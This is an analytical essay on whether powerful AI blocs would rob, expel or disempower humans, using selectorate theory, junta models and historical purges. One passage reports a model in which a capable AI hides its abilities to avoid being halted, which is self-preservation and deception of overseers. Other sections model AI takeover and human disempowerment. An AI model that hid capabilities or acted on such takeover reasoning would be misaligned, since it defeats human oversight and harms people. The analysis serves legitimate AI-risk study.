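Some people who expect AIs to become much richer than humans still doubt that AIs would rob humans. They argue that an AI that is powerful today may become obsolete when newer systems arrive, and it would then want the law to protect its savings. If the AIs seized human property, each would have to wonder whether it would be next. Similarly, human societies don't confiscate the wealth of everybody over 80, partly because younger people would see that they could expect the same treatment.

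On this view, humans' weakness helps them because they would not threaten the AIs' position. The AIs could get rich by working and trading, without the expense of a war. Humans could live on investments and pensions even if nobody needed their work. If the economy grew a hundredfold and humans kept 2 per cent of it, their share would be twice the size of the entire original economy.

The small human share also limits how much AIs can gain by stealing it. Suppose the AIs divide the humans' 2 units in proportion to what each already owns. An AI with 49 units then has 50. If the seizure adds more than 2 percentage points to its risk of later losing everything, it should leave the humans alone. The same figure applies whether there are two AIs or two hundred. So the argument works even if AIs care little about human rights, as long as they believe that robbing humans would set a slightly dangerous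 precedent.

The usual reply is that a rule can protect AIs while leaving humans out. Young people let old people keep their property because they expect to be old themselves. An AI may expect to become obsolete but not to become human, so a rule against taking property from other AIs would protect obsolete AIs just as well as a rule that covered everyone.

People have often protected one group's property while denying another group the same protection. In 1823, the US Supreme Court held in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* that Native American nations could occupy their land but could not sell full title to private buyers. This rule made settlers' titles more secure, because nobody could challenge them with an older purchase from a Native nation. Taking Native land didn't lead settlers to conclude that the government would take theirs next.

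AIs might find it harder to single out humans if the two groups' property were thoroughly mixed. Suppose humans and AIs own shares in the same companies, lend to the same banks and rely on the same registers. The AIs could still cancel the humans' shares, but they would have to decide what to do with every loan and contract that depended on them. An AI that had lent money against human property would lose money if that property were seized, and other AIs might disagree about who counted as human if people had merged their assets with an AI's. These problems would give AIs a practical reason to leave human property alone, but that reason would weaken if they had years to separate it from their own.

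Even a rule that covered humans might not preserve their share. A human who owned a power station could legally sell it to an AI and later discover that the price was far too low. People make systematic mistakes that a much more capable trader could exploit. AIs could therefore end up with nearly all the property while respecting every human title deed.

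## Whether the blocs would still depend on people inside them

This report has so far treated humans as a separate player outside the blocs. But people may also work inside a bloc as engineers, soldiers or officials, and a government or company may still give the bloc's AIs their orders. If a bloc couldn't run without these people, they might influence what it does even if the humans outside it are a null player.

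Selectorate theory, which deals with rulers and the supporters they need, offers a way to think about whether the blocs would still depend on the people inside them. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*.

### Private rewards and public goods

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by two numbers. The selectorate, S, is the number of people who have a say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest number of those people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and W depends on the election rules. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members,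 and W a handful of generals and officials. For simplicity, the theory gives every member of the selectorate equal weight.

The leader has a fixed budget to spend on private rewards and public goods, and keeps whatever is left. Private rewards, such as bribes and monopolies, go only to chosen supporters. Public goods, such as the rule of law and national defence, benefit everybody.

Suppose the budget is $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would give everyone in the country a benefit worth $20.

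| Supporters needed (W) | Private reward for each supporter | Benefit of the public good to each person | What supporters prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $20 | Private rewards |
| 100 | $10 | $20 | The public good |

The two options are equally good for supporters when W is 50. Above 50, the leader has too many supporters to bribe, so people outside the coalition also get $20 each, even though the leader doesn't need them and may not care about them.

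### Why replaceable supporters are cheap

The size of the selectorate affects how much the leader must spend to keep supporters. A challenger can offer the whole budget to supporters who change sides, but can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards. Once in power, the challenger will choose the supporters he or she likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they will be. In the model, a supporter who changes sides has a W/S chance of being chosen, where W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. The current leader's supporters already have a secure place, so they will stay for much less than the challenger offers.

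A simplified version of the model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the leader needs ten supporters, offers only private rewards, and has $1,000 to spend every year. Supporters value each year's money at nine tenths of the previous year's. The figures below come from solving this version, not from the article.

| Selectorate (S) | Chance that the challenger keeps a defector | Yearly payment that keeps each supporter loyal |
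|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 per cent | $18 |
| 100 | 10 per cent | $11 |
| 1,000 | 1 per cent | $10 |

In each case the challenger can offer a supporter $100 for the first year, but the risk of getting nothing later makes the smaller, steady payment just as attractive. The general formula is:

**Total the leader must pay = budget × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − d × W/S)**

The table sets d, the value of next year's money relative to this year's, at 0.9. Patient supporters cost less because they care more about keeping their place, even though patience usually helps a bargainer. With a selectorate of 100 and a d of 0.5, each supporter would cost $53 instead of $11. AIs that plan far ahead might be cheap to keep for the same reason as patient supporters.

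The leader does best with a small winning coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S), while people outside the coalition want the opposite. The leader's own supporters also have reason to oppose a larger selectorate, because it reduces what the leader gives them.

### Replacing people with AIs

Automation could give leaders the small coalition they want. If AIs can fight, keep records and run factories, a leader needs fewer people, and the people no longer needed drop out of W. If the AIs simply obey, the leader may need hardly any supporters. A dictator today has to worry that the generals will plot or that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. A dictator whose weapons obeyed no one else could stay in power even after losing everyone's support.

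If the AIs have goals of their own, they may take people's places in the coalition. W might then stay large, but this wouldn't necessarily help humans. The theory assumes that everyone wants the same public goods. A coalition of AIs might instead want more electricity and computing power, which could be of little use to people or even take resources from them.

Copying might also enlarge the selectorate, though this is an inference from a theory about people. If a bloc can replace any official with a copy of an AI that already does the job well, only its hardware limits the number of possible replacements. A human official would then have little hope of keeping a place under a new leader. But the table suggests that a larger selectorate matters less to a supporter than losing the place altogether, since raising S from 100 to 1,000 lowers a supporter's pay by only about a dollar.

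Copying could make AI supporters less reliable. In coalition theory, supporters stay loyal because they fear losing their own place in the coalition. An AI that is content for any copy of itself to hold that place lacks this fear. And if all the copies make the same decisions, a leader who loses the loyalty of one may lose the loyalty of all of them at once.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument about dependence. They think that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them, and that even autocracies need people to staff their police and armies. They describe three ways in which AI could end this:

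- **Taxes.** A state that lives on taxes from people's work has reason to educate them and keep them productive. If most revenue came from AI, that reason would weaken.
- **Security.** A government can't safely mistreat the population from which it recruits its soldiers, who can also refuse orders. Automated forces would remove both limits and could stop protests before they spread.
- **Law.** People write, interpret and enforce laws, and they use their own judgment in doing so. If AIs took over this work, citizens might no longer understand the rules or be able to challenge them.

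Humans could lose influence inside the blocs without any plot by the AIs. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to automate because those that don't will fall behind their rivals. This pressure would be acute for blocs of similar strength, so the same rivalry that gives humans bargaining power from outside the blocs could cause this loss.

### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to a rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its citizens' work. Such a state can buy the loyalty of its elite and army, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. If an automated state paid its citizens an income, they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

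Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* adds the threat of revolution to selectorate theory. A threatened leader can make a revolt harder to organise by restricting free assembly and information, or can offer people more public goods. The choice depends partly on where the government gets its money. This may be because people who can't meet or communicate freely also produce less, which reduces tax revenue. A government funded by oil loses less revenue, and so would one funded by the output of AIs.

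The comparison with oil states is a warning about power more than about poverty. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) repeat it in *Position*, a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI models, but claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That seems wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which have long given their citizens public jobs, subsidies and free services, but little say in government. Norway, by contrast, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People who enter an age of automation with strong institutions might likewise keep more influence than their economic role alone would give them.

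Even an oil state needs human soldiers, police and officials. A fully automated bloc would not, so it may have even less need to consider people than an oil state does.

### How well selectorate theory has stood up to tests

The best-known evidence for the theory has a serious statistical flaw. Democracies usually have large winning coalitions, so if governments with a large W spend more, researchers must check that the cause is W and not something else about democracy. They usually do this by including both W and a democracy score in the same equation, but the 2003 book included only the part of each country's democracy score that W and S could not predict.

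Clarke and Stone prove in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2008) that this method attributes to W everything W shares with democracy, so the estimate for W is as biased as if the book had left democracy out. The book used the same method for income and several other controls.

When Clarke and Stone used the actual democracy scores and incomes, larger coalitions were associated with lower government spending instead of higher. Only 4 of the 17 results in the chapter on economic growth still supported the theory. In the chapter on public goods and private benefits, 22 of 53 results lost statistical significance or changed direction, and 18 of the remaining 31 shrank by at least half.

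In a 2008 reply, the theory's authors accepted the criticism of their method but reported new tests in which W still had the predicted effect on most of the goods they examined. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody has measured W directly. The book estimated it largely from components of a standard democracy score, so the estimate and the score inevitably rise and fall together.

The criticism offers some hope for people inside the blocs. If democracies treat people well partly because of habits and beliefs, and not only because leaders need many supporters, some of that protection could last after leaders no longer need them. But it would have to continue after AIs replaced the officials and soldiers who hold those beliefs, and AIs would have similar scruples only if someone had trained them to.

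Autocracies raise a different problem for the theory. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, consider it in relation to the "developmental states" of East Asia, whose governments actively promoted economic growth. In 2015 the two political scientists questioned how well the theory explains differences among autocracies. South Korea and Taiwan are awkward cases for a theory based on coalition size, because narrow groups ruled both for decades, yet both invested heavily in schools and grew quickly.

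One explanation is that these rulers wanted strong economies and armies, so they needed educated workers and willing soldiers, even if those people had no say in choosing them. W, the size of the winning coalition, therefore measures only part of a ruler's dependence on people. That makes automation more worrying, because it could remove the need for workers and soldiers as well as for coalition members.

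### How much an AI would pay for human help

Mohseni (2026) models this dependence in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*. (In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners.) In the model, humans and a single AI divide one unit of resources. The AI is fully productive as long as humans get enough to keep working and to maintain the infrastructure it uses. If they get less, it produces only a fraction θ (theta) of what it otherwise would from the same resources. This fraction ranges from 0, if the AI can do nothing without humans, to 1, if it doesn't need them.

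Without humans, the AI could keep all the resources but would produce only θ. An AI that cares about nothing except its own output will therefore never give humans more than a share of 1 − θ. A deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if this condition holds:

**θ < 1 − the share humans need**

Humans need a share large enough both to make them as well off as they were before AI and to keep them working. In Mohseni's illustration, this minimum share is one third. If the AI could produce half as much alone as with human help, it might give humans up to half, which would be enough. If it could produce 80 per cent as much alone, it would give them at most 20 per cent, leaving them worse off than before AI even though it still benefited from their help.

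The condition depends on the fraction of output an AI would lose without humans. The AI's overall capability doesn't appear in it, because a more capable AI produces more both with humans and without them.

Even when a good deal is possible, a strong bargainer might give humans only enough to keep them working. In the illustration, the AI's bargaining power and independence grow together, and humans fall below their old standard of living when θ is only about a third.

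Humans might also have leverage if they could damage the AI's output when talks failed. If they could destroy a tenth of its potential output, it would be willing to give them up to a tenth more of the resources. But as the AI's output grows, the same damage becomes a smaller fraction of it.

Mohseni assumes but does not prove that AIs will become more independent as they become more capable. But people might keep finding new tasks for which AIs need them. Humans also end up worse off than before AI only if the AI wants something they have. If it does, working horses and mules in the United States are an uncomfortable precedent, because most of their population disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

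The model also covers the case where several AIs compete for human help. Competition can raise the humans' share to 1 − θ but no higher, so if θ is 0.9 they get at most a tenth. This limit applies only to what humans add to production. In the world with weights of 49, 49 and 2, the humans can also decide which bloc wins, and a bloc might offer them much more for victory than for their work.

### What would keep people essential

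People will stay essential to a bloc if they control something it needs and can't quickly replace or seize. How useful this control is depends on what they control.

- **Chips.** Installed chips can keep working for years, so a strike at a chip factory would slow a bloc's growth without stopping it. That could still be serious for a bloc whose equally strong rival kept growing.
- **Energy.** Cutting off the power can stop a data centre as soon as its backup supply runs out. The threat fails if the bloc guards the power stations with its own forces or builds others that need no people.
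- **Legal title.** Shareholders can dismiss a company's managers as long as somebody enforces their rights. A bloc that controls the police and the courts can ignore them.
- **Shutdown authority.** An official with the right to switch off an AI has power only if the switch works and the AI can't prevent its use.

Rivalry makes even a small stoppage powerful. Suppose blocs A and B have 49 units each, the humans outside have 2, and people inside A can shut down 3 of A's units. After a shutdown, B would have 49 of the remaining 97 units, which is more than half, and could win alone. A would therefore have good reason to keep these people content, but equally good reason to replace them before a conflict began.

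People can also weaken their position by competing with each other. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups of people, the price falls until the supplier is no better off than it would be without a deal. Ten power companies that undercut each other may have no leverage, but they could have a lot if they agreed to act together.

A group that does control such a bottleneck might use it only for its own benefit. In one of Mohseni's calculations, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI doesn't care about humans at all, the elite stays better off than before AI until θ exceeds 0.92. When θ is only 0.5, the rest of the population already needs the AI to give human welfare a weight of 0.81 out of 1 to stay better off, though this number depends on the units the model uses. The gap comes from assuming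 that the majority has less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, it would need no care from the AI when θ is 0.5.

Selectorate theory implies a similar risk. If a bloc needs only ten engineers, it can pay each of them $100, and they will prefer that to a public good worth $20 to each person. The engineers would help the rest of humanity only if they chose to demand something for others as well.

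Shutdown authority also requires people to know when to use it. Mohseni considers humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding its abilities has few drawbacks and usually works, a capable AI will hide them whatever its goals, since even an AI that cares about humans may want to keep running. The humans' tests then fail to reveal how capable it is. Mohseni therefore recommends that people not base decisions to halt an AI on its capability alone, and that they also track how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans.

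## What happens to junior partners after victory

Suppose bloc A and the humans have defeated bloc B, and both have kept their promises so far. Riker thought a coalition is in most danger at this point. Once it has no opponents left to take from, any further gain for one member has to come from another. He expected the victors of a total war to keep treating every gain as somebody's loss for some time after the peace, and so to turn on each other.

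### Three victories

Riker examined diplomacy after the defeat of Napoleon and after the two world wars, and concluded that "the winning coalitions of total war do not long survive victory". Davis, in *Victims of Success?*, studied the same cases and two smaller wars. He found that only 1945 fits the usual account, in which allies fall out over the spoils or each other's growing strength, and then only partly.

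The first case initially seemed to support Riker. In January 1815, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with defeated France against their own allies, Russia and Prussia. But in November the four victors renewed their alliance, and in 1818 they admitted France to it. Their cooperation lasted in some form until the Crimean War of the 1850s. Slantchev argues that the victors behaved very differently from eighteenth-century states, but that we can explain this without assuming their preferences had changed. That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that selfish winners can sometimes find restraint worthwhile.

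After 1918, Britain and France disagreed about how much Germany should pay them, and French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr in 1923 to collect the money. Britain stayed neutral rather than side with Germany, and in 1925 all four countries signed the Locarno agreements. After 1945, the United States and the Soviet Union did become enemies. Davis points out that the Americans at first accepted large Soviet gains, and thinks Stalin's refusal to allow free elections in Eastern Europe did more to make the two countries enemies than the balance of power did.

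A junior partner may care less than Davis does about why its allies turn on it. Prussia and Austria defeated Denmark together in 1864 and fought each other two years later. Austria lost that war, but Davis doesn't count it as evidence for the usual account because they fought over who would unify Germany, not over the Danish spoils.

*Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Phillips and Wolford, 2021) reports that in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later fought each other. Such wars were more likely when power shifted within the coalition, unless the defeated side was strong enough to give the victors a reason to stay together.

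Peace among the strongest victors doesn't necessarily protect the weakest. Polish forces fought on the Allied side throughout the Second World War in Europe. At Yalta in February 1945, the three largest allies agreed on new borders for Poland and on the make-up of its government, without inviting the Polish government in exile. Britain and the United States stopped recognizing the government in exile that July. They were still trying to get along with Stalin, and Poland was one of the concessions they could make.

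### A majority that can expel the rest

The economist Gordon Tullock expected a junta (a small group that rules after seizing power) to shrink until one man was left, as its members plotted against each other and the losers dropped out. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin later used a model they had published in 2008 to explain why the shrinking can stop earlier.

Each member of the junta has a fixed weight, and no promise about the future is binding. Any group with more than half the total weight can expel everyone else for good. The weight of those expelled disappears, and the survivors then face the same choice among themselves. All members look ahead, and they want above all to survive and, second, to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

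In a coalition of three members with weights of 3, 4 and 5, any two could expel the third. But if 3 and 4 expelled 5, the member with 4 would have more than half of the remaining 7 and could then expel the member with 3. The member with 3 foresees this and refuses to join. The weaker member of every other pair refuses for the same reason. No member can expel the others alone, so all three stay.

If a member with a weight of 10 joins the junta, the total rises to 22, so a majority needs more than 11. The newcomer can't reach that alone, and nobody will join it, because it would outweigh any one or two partners once the others had gone. The original three have a combined weight of 12 and are safe from one another, so they expel the newcomer even though it is the strongest member.

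A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it both has more than half of its weight and is itself self-enforcing. This sounds circular, but one can apply it by starting with the smallest groups:

1. One member alone is self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to expel.
2. Two members of unequal weight are not, because the stronger will expel the weaker.
3. Three members of unequal weight are, provided none has more than half.

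If several self-enforcing groups could expel the rest, the one with the smallest total weight takes over. Its members prefer it because each member's weight is a larger share of that smaller total.

A very weak member can be safe in such a world. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) gives the example of a junta whose members have weights of 20, 11, 7 and 3. If the member with 3 were removed, the member with 20 would have more than half of the remaining 38 and would expel the other two. Those two therefore have good reason to keep the weakest member.

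### Humans with 2 units

The cases below apply this definition to AI blocs and humans. They are calculations based on the model and don't come from any published study.

| Weights of the blocs | Weight of humans | Humans' Shapley–Shubik index | Who survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 and 48.5 | 2 | 1/3 | Everyone |
| 49 and 49 | 2 | 1/3 | Both blocs |
| 36, 31.5 and 30.5 | 2 | 0 | The two smaller blocs and the humans |
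| 36, 33 and 29 | 2 | 0 | All three blocs |

In the first row, A and B together could easily expel the humans. But A would then have 49.5 of the remaining 98 units, which is more than half, and could expel B, so B refuses to take part. The humans refuse to help either bloc against the other, because they would then be alone with the winner. All three therefore stay, although nobody has promised anything and neither bloc cares about people.

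The second row is the world where humans looked strongest on the power indices. Each bloc has exactly 49 units, so after they expel the humans, neither has more than half of the remaining 98 and neither has anything to fear from the other. Moving half a unit from one bloc to the other changes whether the humans survive but not their power index. The original model leaves out exact ties, which hardly ever occur by chance. They matter here because two blocs might create one on purpose.

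In the third row the humans are a null player, since any two blocs have a majority without them, yet they stay and the largest bloc is expelled. The two smaller blocs have 62 units together and could expel everybody else, but the bloc with 31.5 would then dominate the one with 30.5. If they keep the humans, the larger of the two has 31.5 out of 64, just short of half. The only other self-enforcing majority contains all three blocs and has 98 units. The two smaller blocs prefer the coalition with the humans, where they hold 49 and 48 per cent of the power instead of 32 and 31. In this model, then, a null player can still be needed in the coalition that forms next. Under Niou and Ordeshook's theorem, the humans would have been in danger, because they belong to no minimal winning coalition.

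In the last row, the humans' 2 units are too few to do this job. A coalition of the humans with the blocs of 33 and 29 would have 64 units, and the bloc with 33 would have more than half. In the other two coalitions of two blocs and the humans, the larger bloc would also have more than half. The three blocs are safe from one another without the humans, so they expel only the humans.

More generally, humans among three unequal blocs are safe if two blocs differ in weight by no more than the humans' weight. They are also safe if removing them would give the largest bloc a majority, as in the junta of 20, 11, 7 and 3.

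All of this assumes that the players look several moves ahead. If B thinks only about the next move, it will help A expel the humans and discover its mistake afterwards. Jandoc and Juarez (2019) tested a version of the model experimentally. As players gained experience, they behaved more strategically, and their choices moved closer to those the model predicts for farsighted players. They also played more rationally when they knew that many of their opponents were short-sighted. Capable AIs would presumably look at least as far ahead as experimental subjects do.

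Some experimental evidence also supports the idea that strength can be a handicap. In *Too Big to Prevail*, players first form a coalition and can later renegotiate how to divide the prize. A very strong player is a risky partner because it can demand more once the coalition exists. The experiment confirmed that being too strong can hurt a player, a problem humans would not have as junior partners.

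### What the blocs could do about it

The humans' safety in the first row depends on B's fear of A. If A and B find a way to bind themselves never to expel each other, perhaps with a treaty program, they can remove the humans at once and raise their shares of the power from 49.5 and 48.5 per cent to 50.5 and 49.5 per cent. The humans then lose their protection even though all the weights are unchanged.

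A binding promise between B and the humans would have the opposite effect. Together they have 50.5 units, enough to expel A and raise B's share to 96 per cent. A would gain almost as much from making such a promise to the humans. So the humans could do well if any party can make binding promises to any other, or if none can. They are in danger if only the blocs can make binding promises to each other, which is what Yudkowsky expects.

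The blocs could also do without a promise if they could take the humans' 2 units instead of destroying them, because they could then stop once each had 50 units, as in Niou and Ordeshook's theory. B would have to make sure that A took only half a unit, but the blocs have good reason to watch each other closely.

Even if the humans' share can't be seized, A could gain by making itself less threatening. Polborn and Polborn mention an extension by Fan (2019), in which players may destroy some of their own power to make an alliance credible. If A scrapped one unit, perhaps by switching off some of its data centres, both blocs would have 48.5 and could safely expel the humans. A would then hold half of the remaining power, slightly more than the 49.5 per cent it started with.

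### Fights that either side might win

Polborn and Polborn keep the structure of the junta model but let the weaker side win sometimes. If the attackers have a combined weight of a and the defenders d, the attackers win with this probability:

**Chance that the attackers win = aᵅ ÷ (aᵅ + dᵅ)**

With an α (alpha) of 1, the odds equal the ratio of strengths, and with an α of 3, they equal the cube of that ratio. A very large α brings back the original model. In peace, each player's share of the benefits equals its weight. War is assumed to destroy nothing.

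Under these rules, two survivors of unequal strength never stay at peace if α is above 1, because the stronger one expects to gain by attacking. Players still form alliances, knowing that they will fight their partners afterwards. For most values of α, no division of power among three players is stable.

A weak player can also be drawn into a war that it would never have agreed to start. Suppose three blocs have 25, 35 and 40 units, and their chances of winning are calculated from the formula with α at 8. If the two weaker blocs attack the strongest, they will probably win, but the weakest would then have to fight its partner. Its overall chance of being the last survivor is only 6 per cent, so it prefers peace, which gives it 25 per cent. But the middle bloc can attack without the weakest bloc's agreement. The weakest must then either join or wait to face the winner, which will probably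 be the strongest bloc. Waiting gives it only a 3 per cent chance, so it joins. The middle bloc expects this, and its own chance of taking everything is 90 per cent.

The same calculation is discouraging for humans with 2 units facing bloc A with 49.5 and bloc B with 48.5, even if α is only 3. A won't attack the humans first, because B would then join them, raising its own chance of final victory from about 48.5 to 51.5 per cent. A attacks B instead. The humans do best to stay out of that fight, but the rivalry protects them only until one bloc wins. They then face the winner alone, with about one chance in 15,000 of defeating it.

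Destructive wars would make A more cautious. If a war between the blocs destroyed 5 per cent of everything, A would lose by starting one. But the blocs could then live together safely after removing the humans, and both would gain from removing them if that used up less than 2 per cent of the total. Polborn and Polborn make the general point that the costs of war can pacify two players while having an ambiguous effect on three. Humans would be safest if removing them took a lot of resources, and the destructiveness of a war between the blocs can't protect them if it takes few.

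### How rulers treat the people who helped them

The Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924 is Polborn and Polborn's main historical example. Seven men formally shared power. Stalin first joined Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to expel Kamenev and Zinoviev, while Trotsky stayed out. Stalin then removed Trotsky from the leadership, followed in 1929 and 1930 by his three remaining partners. He later had five of the other six killed, and Tomsky killed himself before he could be arrested. In the original junta model, Kamenev and Bukharin would have foreseen this and refused to help. Either they misjudged Stalin or they thought refusing was even riskier.

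In selectorate theory, rulers have a simple motive for such purges. Taking power may require more supporters than keeping it. A leader who needs W supporters to stay in office gains nothing from keeping more, but has to reward each extra one. The same applies to humans who were useful during a war and are no longer needed.

A purge also endangers the ruler, since its targets may strike first. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2017) found that dictators tend to purge rivals when those rivals are least able to respond, especially soon after a successful coup, rather than when they pose the greatest threat. If AI blocs behaved similarly, the humans would be in most danger immediately after the victory, before anyone had recovered enough to object.

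*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who wants to take power from his allies. In the model, the allies can restrain him by threatening a coup, and they often carry out the threat. Insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost office unconstitutionally after 1945. But the threat works only while the allies are strong enough to make it. A dictator who accumulates power without provoking a successful coup eventually becomes secure, and his allies then keep only what he chooses to leave them. Humans with 2 units beside a bloc with 98 would be in the position of those weakened allies from the first day.

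Rulers sometimes prefer weaker subordinates. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a survey of research on dictatorships, covers the common practice of appointing loyalists to posts that call for competence. A less capable minister is less likely to organise a coup. An AI bloc worried about its own members or partners might likewise prefer to leave some tasks to humans, although this would not give them a share of power.

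### Votes and force in Hungary

These models all give each player a single weight. Hungary after the Second World War shows what can happen to junior and even senior partners when players have two kinds of weight and one can override the other.

In Hungary's election of November 1945, the Smallholders' Party won 57 per cent of the vote and 245 of the 409 seats in parliament. The Communists won 17 per cent of the vote, about as much as the Social Democrats. The Smallholders had enough seats to govern alone, which made every other party a null player. But the Soviet army occupied the country, and the Soviet authorities insisted on a coalition in which the Communists ran the interior ministry, which controlled the police.

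The Communists then removed their partners a few at a time. In March 1946, they and their allies on the left pressed the Smallholders into expelling twenty deputies. In February 1947, Soviet forces arrested the Smallholders' general secretary, Béla Kovács. The Smallholder prime minister, Ferenc Nagy, resigned from abroad that May, and in August the party received only 15 per cent of the vote in an election marked by fraud. The Social Democrats had sided with the Communists against the Smallholders, but in June 1948 the Communists absorbed their party after forcing out the leaders who opposed a merger.

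If power is measured by seats in parliament, the junta model wrongly predicts that the Smallholders would expel the Communists. If it is measured by control of the police and the army, the model predicts the correct winner, but not that the takeover would last three years or that the Social Democrats would help. The Communists could move slowly because none of their partners could call on a force as strong as the Soviet one.

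Humans might enter a world of AI blocs with something like the Smallholders' majority, through company shares, votes or legal authority. A bloc that ran the security forces could ignore that majority. It could also deal with people one group at a time, as the Communists did, so that they never all had a reason to resist together.

### Partners who would be next

A junior partner is safer while the winning bloc still has a rival to worry about, but that bloc would have little reason to fight for a settlement that left its rival strong.

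Humans are also safer if nobody can take over their share. If their 2 units are work that people do willingly, or systems that fail without them, the blocs can't split those units to reach 50 each. The blocs can still expel the humans and lose the units, as the junta model assumes, so this protects the humans only if the weaker bloc also fears what would happen after the expulsion.

Leaders sometimes have reason to build that fear into the alliance themselves. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) starts from the problem that supporters struggle to trust a new leader to reward them. A leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support. He can recruit more by bringing his supporters together in a court that would turn on him if he cheated any one of them. Humans could ask for something similar before joining a bloc, such as a council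 of all its partners with the means to punish it. This would work only if the other partners were strong enough to punish the bloc and saw a betrayal of the humans as a threat to themselves.

When one strong partner turns on the junior partner, the other strong partner might not see in time that it is in danger too. After Caesar's death, Octavian, Mark Antony and the much weaker Lepidus divided the Roman world between them. When Octavian stripped Lepidus of his armies and provinces in 36 BC, Antony didn't intervene. He and Octavian seemed about equally strong, so he may have thought he had nothing to fear from losing Lepidus. Octavian defeated Antony five years later.
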